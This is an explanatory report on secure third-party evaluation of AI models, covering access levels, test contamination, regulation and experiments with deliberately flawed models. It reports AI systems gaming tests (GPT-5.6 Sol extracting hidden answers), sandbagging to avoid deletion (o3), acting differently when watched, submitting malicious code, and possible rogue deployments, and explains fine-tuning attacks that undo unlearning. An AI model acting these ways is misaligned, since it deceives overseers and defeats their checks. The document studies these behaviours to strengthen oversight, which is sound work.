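# Secure third-party evaluation of AI models: testable claims, pilot facilities and criteria for success

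## What secure third-party evaluation is and what each side must protect

Secure third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by an organisation separate from its developer, under technical controls that prevent the evaluator from obtaining the model and the developer from obtaining the tests. The developer is the company that built the model, and the evaluator can be a private body or a government institute.

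MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, holds a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed, some of which try to elicit help with chemical and other weapons. Google DeepMind holds Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it keeps private. If MLCommons sends the prompts to Google's servers, Google can read them, and a later model may train on them. If Google sends the model to the evaluator, it loses control of the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a pilot that tried to avoid both outcomes by running the test inside encrypted hardware. Outside evaluators more commonly send their prompts to the developer's servers and trust what the developer tells them about logging.

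### The parts of a model

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who copies the weights more or less has the model. To process a text, the computer combines it with the weights layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations. The activations change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same across texts.

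The last layer outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula converts these logits into probabilities by dividing exp(*zᵢ*), where *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i*, by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all tokens *j*. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary user sees only the chosen tokens, so an evaluator who also sees the probabilities learns more from each run. For example, if the model gives "Yes" a 3% probability of being its first word, the evaluator can read that number directly, while a user would have to ask the same question hundreds of times and count how often the answer starts with "Yes" to estimate it.

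Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators can use it to tell whether a model failed at a task or declined to try. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Evaluators want to fine-tune models because this can reveal abilities that a developer's safety training has hidden.

### Three kinds of access

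*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to run a test set, try prompts that might bypass the model's safeguards, or run an automated search for bad answers using only those outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities or the activations at certain layers, and sometimes the ability to alter them. White-box access means the full weights and their documentation, though the paper classes documentation separately as "outside-the-box" access. An evaluator with the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, and use them to guide a search for failures.

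The clearest reason to examine a model's internals is to look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that one particular phrase sets off. An evaluator who sees only outputs has to guess the phrase. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare output-only testing to biology without a microscope. They list methods that use gradients to look for such triggers, and others that push the activations in a chosen direction and measure how the answers change.

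*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A behaviour that appears only after an evaluator edits the model's activations may never reach a user. It may still matter if users can fine-tune the model or if somebody steals it, but the evaluator then has to argue that the behaviour could arise in those cases.

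The boundaries between the three categories also vary by source. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues treat fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box. A reader therefore learns little from "we had grey-box access" until the evaluator lists the signals, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues propose formal access levels.

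### Claims, evaluations and audits

A safety claim is a statement about a model that a test could show to be false. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluation can produce a score even if nobody has made a claim. An audit is broader. A qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the company's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction error", which means testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model could pass every chemistry test while the company's own staff use a version without safeguards on a badly protected network. A secure evaluation can give an audit evidence about the model, but it does not examine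 the rest of the company.

"The model is safe for release" is not yet a claim in this sense, because nobody has said what result would contradict it. Here are three claims that could stand in its place, with invented numbers:

1. With its release safeguards on, the model gives prohibited help on fewer than 10 of the evaluator's 1,000 hidden chemistry prompts.
2. With its refusals removed, the model scores at most five points higher on a hidden test of laboratory troubleshooting than the developer's previous model.
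3. The weights that the evaluator tested are the weights that customers use.

A tenth prohibited answer would refute the claim about prompts, and an evaluator needs only black-box access to find it. That claim covers only the 1,000 prompts tested. To extend it to chemistry questions in general, the evaluator would have to show that the prompts fairly represent them. Testing the troubleshooting claim requires a version of the model that developers rarely share outside the company. Testing the claim about matching weights requires no prompts, only a trustworthy way to identify a version. This claim matters because, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a developer may have a commercial reason to swap versions between the test and the sale.

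All three claims could be true and the model could still be dangerous, for instance because it can write effective malware. Someone has to judge whether the tested claims together justify releasing the model, and that judgement depends on much that no single test covers.

### What each side wants to keep

Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the model's owner and the evaluator each require something that the other wants to keep private. Let P(M) be what the owner wants to keep private and R(M) what the owner requires from the evaluator, and let P(E) and R(E) be the same for the evaluator. The problem exists when P(M) overlaps with R(E) and P(E) overlaps with R(M).

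The owner must protect the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and which a thief could use without any of the owner's safeguards. It must also protect the architecture, training methods, training data and details of the safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms, including architecture, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a new design would benefit financially. Some of this information can leak without anyone copying the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees token probabilities may be able to work out the model's internal dimensions. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

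The evaluator needs to keep its prompts, its scoring method and sometimes the subject matter private. A good set of questions about nerve agents, for example, is itself hazardous. On the scoring method, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the car's software recognised the official test from steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

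The developer may not strictly need anything from the evaluator's private set, since it can do without reading the questions. It wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling the access securely, and the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch everything the evaluator types. This seems to be the crux of the problem, because the second overlap might disappear if the developer could get its assurance some other way.

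Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can give evaluators less help when they keep their approach secret from it. After one outside test of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that deeper access and better documentation would provide much of the same benefit, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. This is plausible for a well-staffed evaluator, but less so for a small one with a week to finish.

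### How tests leak into training

A model that has trained on a test's questions can score well by recalling them, a problem called contamination. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checked 31 open models on two mathematics benchmarks by comparing how well each model predicted the original wording and a paraphrase. About half appeared to have trained on benchmark material. This finding mostly concerns the practice problems that benchmarks publish for training, so it does not show that half the models had seen the test. The evidence of training on the test questions themselves was more limited. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every sampled five-token sequence in 25 problems from one of the tests.

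*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers. The site let some developers test many private variants and publish only the best, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Hidden prompts would help against that kind of training, but they would not stop a developer from publishing only the best of 27 scores. Preventing that requires a rule about what the parties must publish.

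Repeated exposure to a test during training can spoil it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. Scores stayed near those of models that had not seen the test up to about ten copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the answers without learning any mathematics from them.

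For an evaluator who worries about one careless log file, the ten-copy threshold is mildly reassuring. I would not lean on it, though.

The largest of these models had 344 million weights, thousands of times fewer than today's leading systems. Even one copy of the test made the models better at predicting its text. The same number of copies helped larger models more, but further training on fresh text diluted the effect, so the threshold for a leading model is unknown.

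Evidence from leading models is cruder but hard to dismiss. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that researchers used one model to try to get three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce material from a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or details of the problem text. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The auditors found these faults by reading the tasks, so faults in a secret test, which few people can read, are more likely to go unnoticed.

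### Why contracts and promises leave a gap

The usual remedy is a contract, often with a promise of "zero data retention", meaning the developer will not store the prompts. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, requires such agreements from every model provider it tests. It still calls the tasks it uses for this testing "Semi-Private", acknowledging that they pass through other companies' servers and may leak to a limited extent over time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation keeps a separate set of 120 fully private tasks for final competition scoring.

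A prompt reaches the developer's servers as readable text, and the evaluator cannot see what happens to it there. The evaluator can enforce a contract only if somebody notices a breach. Xu and colleagues explain that this is hard because developers of closed models seldom reveal their training data or the logits that the more sensitive checks need, and because a model that has seen both the practice problems and the test can look much like a model that has seen neither. This does not mean that developers routinely break their word. Trask and colleagues grant that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside test prompts confidential, and they worry about accidents as well as bad faith.

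Contracts protect the developer imperfectly too, because a lawsuit cannot retrieve copied weights. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, can probably contain the risk. Casper and colleagues would go further and let evaluators run their analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues object that this arrangement also leaves the evaluator's tests on the developer's servers.

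Secure enclaves could replace some of this trust with checks that each side makes for itself. An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Anyone planning a small trial of enclaves needs to decide which safety claims it can test, what kind of facility should run it, whose machines, staff and rules it should use, and which results, fixed in advance, would count as success or failure.

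## What outside evaluators are given today

Outside evaluators already test many leading models before release. Some developers give them internal reports, raw reasoning or versions without safeguards, but rarely access to the model's internals. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted such white-box access on a closed commercial model. A secure pilot has to improve on these arrangements, which vary a good deal between evaluators and even between two models from the same company.

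### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe an AISI study that tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab would sabotage safety work. The study covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. AISI could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so the researchers had less evidence for interpreting cases where GPT-5 left a task unfinished.

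Outside evaluators often have little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deception in models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI and its American counterpart have had fuller access when testing safeguards. For these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic provided several versions of their safety classifiers (separate models that screen prompts and answers), details of how the safeguards fit together, and lists of known weaknesses.

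In September 2026, Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI for pre-release testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time the company had left AISI out of these tests. The decision followed an AISI test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. A human rejected the code, and Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* says AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations, but does not explain why Mythos 5.1 was treated differently.

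Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The US government reversed that request in October. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Protected hardware would not have helped AISI here, because the obstacle was a political request.

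The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from across government can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST did not announce how long CAISI has to test a model, or whether it gets access to activations or weights.

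### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, has published one of the more detailed accounts of its terms of access. To test GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. It received all three through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not state how many days it had.

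This access was not enough for METR to produce a usable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were discarded. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A secure enclave would not have solved this problem, because a model can exploit a badly built test just as easily inside one.

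METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential details and did not lead it to change any conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

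METR also reviews documents, including an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026). For another review, METR received a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The broadest access that METR describes came in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from that work that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge.

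Apollo Research has worked with all the leading developers on pre-release tests, according to its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). It had less than a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in a joint project with OpenAI it edited the o3 model's reasoning and found that o3 behaved worse once remarks about being tested were removed. So at least one developer has let outsiders go beyond black-box methods, although in a research project rather than a routine pre-release check.

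### Three levels of access

Each of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, AL1 to AL3, covers the model, information about it, and time.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries; versions from different points in training; a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse; chain of thought; a switch for the safety classifiers | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the software picks tokens; token probabilities; classifier responses | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and classifiers; fine-tuning towards a goal that the evaluator defines |
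| Information | Standing instructions and tools; topics in and out of the training data; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | Tool, data and sampling settings; detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed make-up of the training data; design of the software around the model; full internal reports and transcripts; classifier thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
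| Might suit | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the result, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

Under AL1, an evaluator gets a version of the model that does not refuse, can switch off the classifiers and learns how the safeguards work. This is more than Charnock and colleagues' summary of AL1, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. Several of the tests above fell short of AL1. METR's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol came fairly close, but AISI lacked GPT-5's full chain of thought, and a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about a quarter of the minimum time under AL1.

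A developer can mix levels, such as AL2 access to the model with AL1 information, and can choose a different mix for each release. Some combinations waste effort. For example, an evaluator with one week can hardly read full internal reports, let alone build new tests from them. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short test, so they are attractive for a small pilot, where machine time will probably be scarce.

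### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets out one way to comply. Under the Code's 2025 text, a signatory commits to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already passed assessment, or the developer searched early and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The Act's original timetable let the European Commission begin enforcing the Act's requirements for these models with fines in August 2026.

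The Code calls for "appropriate" access without listing what that includes, so the last row of the table is an interpretation, which Charnock and colleagues base on several provisions. One treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Another, on monitoring after release, requires signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. The inference is reasonable, but a developer's lawyer could dispute it.

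Apollo Research reads the Code's provision that mentions activations, gradients and logits as describing adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators, while Charnock and colleagues apply the same appendix to outside evaluators. Apollo also wants the EU to clarify that "state of the art" access includes activations, which Charnock and colleagues mostly leave to AL3. Any such standard is somewhat circular, because if "best practice" means what developers commonly accept, developers can keep the minimum low by all offering little.

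American law requires less. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with the disclosure rule by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law, as enacted, gives outside evaluators a right to test a model or specifies how much access they must get.

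Federal testing is voluntary. The Trump administration finalised a set of tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but a White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not compare its text with the EU Code.

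### The dispute over deeper access

In their joint proposal, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argue that models increasingly recognise tests, and that an evaluator who reads only the outputs and the chain of thought will miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The chain of thought alone cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at noticing tests or notices them without mentioning it.

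They propose parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what a developer's own staff used in their tests. Anthropic, for example, has suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in two of its models and measured how their behaviour changed. Under parity, it would offer outsiders a "steerable endpoint", a version of the model that lets them apply the same suppression through an API. The weights would stay on Anthropic's servers.

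Under the proposal, a developer can refuse access if it demonstrates that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Apollo Research does not say who would judge the demonstration, and under private agreements that would presumably be the developer. Parity also does not entitle outside evaluators to use methods the developer never tried, though these may be where an independent evaluator would add most. With a steerable endpoint on the developer's servers, the evaluator's prompts are on those servers too, so parity addresses only one side of the mutual privacy problem. Apollo Research suggests protected, isolated environments for sensitive access but leaves the technical details to later research. It also has an interest in the outcome, since deeper access would make its own services more useful.

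The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, starts from the developer's internal process. It writes that third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" that process, and gives them three functions:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its reasoning. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports fit here.
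- Robustness work applies the outsider's own methods, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or tries to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation lends the developer expertise that it lacks, for instance in biosecurity or classified subjects.

These functions match current practice fairly well and help explain why access differs. Someone reviewing documents may not need access to the model, while someone repeating a test needs a nearly identical version of it and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult to arrange. It is less strict about independence, allowing robustness work to involve "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent", so a developer could fill part of that role with its own employees.

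The Forum also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. This is easy to apply when assessors repeat a known test, but it works less well when they search for unknown faults, because neither side can tell beforehand which information will matter.

The security argument behind this recommendation is stronger for some kinds of access than for others. Developers already give outsiders helpful-only models, or versions close to them, even though a malicious evaluator could use one to plan a cyberattack. They have also shared known weaknesses in their safeguards with government institutes. Fear of misuse therefore cannot explain withholding token probabilities, which are of little use to a criminal. Probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, but companies have offered them before, and Charnock and colleagues consider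 AL2 "clearly within reach". Activations and gradients carry a greater risk because an evaluator might use them to reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Developers' caution about sharing them seems justified unless a technical barrier limits what the evaluator can take away.

Evaluators' own precautions also offer some protection. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This reduces the chance of a careless leak, but a developer still has to trust METR to follow its policy.

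### Access that stays out of view

All of this comes from arrangements that somebody chose to publish or leak. Charnock and colleagues based their access levels on public reports and acknowledge that real access may differ. METR keeps non-public access and its relationships with developers confidential, so a report that doesn't mention token probabilities does not prove that METR lacked them. Published accounts could also overstate access, since developers have more reason to publicise generous terms than a refusal.

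Developers' refusals seldom become public. The Mythos 5.1 case was reported in the press, and it involved a well-known government institute that people expected to take part. A small evaluator that is refused access to activations may have signed an agreement that forbids it to disclose the refusal, and it will probably want to be invited back. There is therefore no way to know how often developers refuse, which requests they refuse, or whether evaluators have stopped asking.

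These accounts also do not show how much the missing access matters. Researchers would need to test the same model with different levels of access and know which answer was correct. For released models the correct answer is not known, so the better evidence comes from models in which researchers planted the flaw themselves.

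## Experiments on models with known flaws

One team of researchers plants a flaw in an ordinary model by training it to hide an ability or pursue a secret aim. A second team, which doesn't know what the first has done, tries to find out. The first team knows the right answer, so it can count the flaws the second team misses. If it also hands over models without such a flaw, it can count false alarms, which matter because an evaluator who flags every model will never miss a flaw.

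Researchers call models with deliberately planted flaws "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Results from these models may not carry over to other models. A flaw planted through brief extra training may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, or harder if the builders also trained the model to evade detection.

The experiments bear on four kinds of claim a developer might make about its model: that it has lost some hazardous knowledge, that it is not hiding an ability, that it has no secret objective, and that it behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

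### Removed hazardous knowledge

A developer may say that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because extra training has removed the relevant knowledge, a process called unlearning. Researchers often check this with WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,300 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology that a weapon-maker might find useful. Random guessing scores about 25%.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a low score means that a model has lost the knowledge. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and kept eight versions from each method as training progressed. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the biology knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the model's input text, as any user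 could. The other six changed the model itself, by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for the best version from each of four methods.

| | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best attack on the model | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
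| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

The unlearning score rises when a method removes hazardous knowledge and falls when it damages general ability. Let *H* and *H′* be the WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after unlearning, and *U* and *U′* the corresponding weighted averages of three general tests. The score is [(*H* − *H′*) − (*U* − *U′*)] / (*H* − 0.25), so a method that reduces WMDP-Bio accuracy to chance (0.25) and leaves the general average unchanged scores 1. For representation rerouting, WMDP-Bio accuracy falls by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01, which gives 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96.

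An evaluator limited to those five input attacks would have seen that method's score change by two points and accepted the developer's claim. Attacks on the model brought the score back to 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and no fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps (updates of the weights) or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper attack resistance held up much better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluent text.

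These attacks are also useful for evaluating models that users can reach only through prompts. No evaluator can try every prompt, so the worst answer found only shows that the model is at least that bad. Che and colleagues found that the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI staff then ran an unpublished attack, whose details most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what some undiscovered prompt might extract. However, all 65 models derive from one model with 8 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) collects similar attacks and defences in a single toolkit, which should make it easier to check whether they do.

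Fine-tuning a model on biology might teach it biology. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a similar effect can occur even when the training examples do not contain the answers. The experiment used Phi-1.5, which was released before the test, a set of questions about invented authors, was written, so it could not have known the answers. After training on 100 to 500 of the questions, the model was significantly more accurate on questions it had not seen, evidently because the questions share patterns that help with guessing. If Phi-1.5 had been an "unlearned" model, an evaluator would have wrongly reported that the forgotten knowledge had come back.

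Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to input attacks. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Marking the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore hold the answers, but this does not prove that it does. The attack they had in mind tuned its prompt on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the prompt could have come to contain the answers to hundreds of others.

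Their follow-up experiment is more informative. They trained a small Llama model on the test until the model had memorised it, tuned a prompt on that model, and then gave the prompt to the original model, which had not undergone any unlearning. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that gain may have come from answers that leaked into the prompt, and some from the prompt helping a weak model make better use of what it already knew.

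The question format also affects the results. Under one input attack, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when researchers measured which letter it preferred, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Multiple-choice tests can also mislead in the other direction. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve methods and found that these tests often overstate how well unlearning has worked, because they ignore what the model writes when it answers freely.

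Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal worked on both the Che and the Feng papers, whose results are compatible. One training step on 64 passages from biology papers can hardly teach a model the answers to most of 1,300 questions. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which five examples of biology that the model was supposed to keep raised an unlearned model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, two points below its score before unlearning, and they accept this as a sign of weak unlearning. When a test uses more examples, or examples closer to the forbidden material, a higher score could come from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove or from knowledge the test itself taught the model.

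The clearest way to test whether the model remembered the hazardous material or relearned it would be to train a second model from scratch without that material and run the same attacks on it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that nobody can afford to do this for a modern language model. Researchers therefore know what the model could do before unlearning, but not what knowledge was left afterwards. A developer could avoid the dispute by making a narrower claim, for example that fine-tuning on 128 examples does not raise the score above 35%. Whether the model remembered the biology or relearned it makes little difference to someone who has stolen the weights.

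### Suppressed capability

A model is sandbagging when it underperforms on purpose. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test, then gave enough wrong answers to fail. Evaluators know about cases like this largely because they can read the model's reasoning, so sandbagging is harder to detect when the model writes nothing about it.

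In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up that harder case at AISI, together with staff from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them performed badly unless the input contained a password, and the password had to raise the score by at least 10 points on at least one test to prove that the model had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

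The blue team had the full weights from the start. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but it could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 worked examples. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model.

| Model | What the red team had done | Without training | With training |
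|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

It classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first phase it announced that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules probably inflated its confidence, since to win it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, but they do not explain why it so often mistook one kind for the other.

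Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. But benign models often seemed to be hiding their abilities. Yew, for example, was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size and mistook its poor results for concealment.

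Prompting worked no better. The blue team tried sixteen additional standing instructions, some of them Bible verses, on the theory that only a sandbagging model would improve without a good reason, but benign models improved too. However, Oak's eight-point gain on the hacking puzzles led the team to suspect it, which was the team's only correct verdict in the first phase.

Examining activations worked somewhat better. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score, and the blue team trained its probes to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's scores were high across many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had expected, and on Oak they produced no usable signal. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. It would have done somewhat better by acting on them, but had no good way to know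 that.

Fine-tuning worked best. The blue team took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and tracked its score on that task. This fully recovered Cedar's hidden ability. The team ran out of time to try the same method with Oak on the hacking puzzles, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

Oak's password, however, raised its score on those puzzles by only 13 points, so the training must have added ability as well as uncovering it. Feng and colleagues raised the same objection in a different setting. Training also raised Baobab's score on a science test and the trusted reference model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points each, even though neither model had hidden abilities. Other kinds of training were less useful. Training on examples from one task unlocked Cedar on other tasks but had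 no effect on Oak, which had only one hidden skill. Training the models to stop refusing requests unlocked neither.

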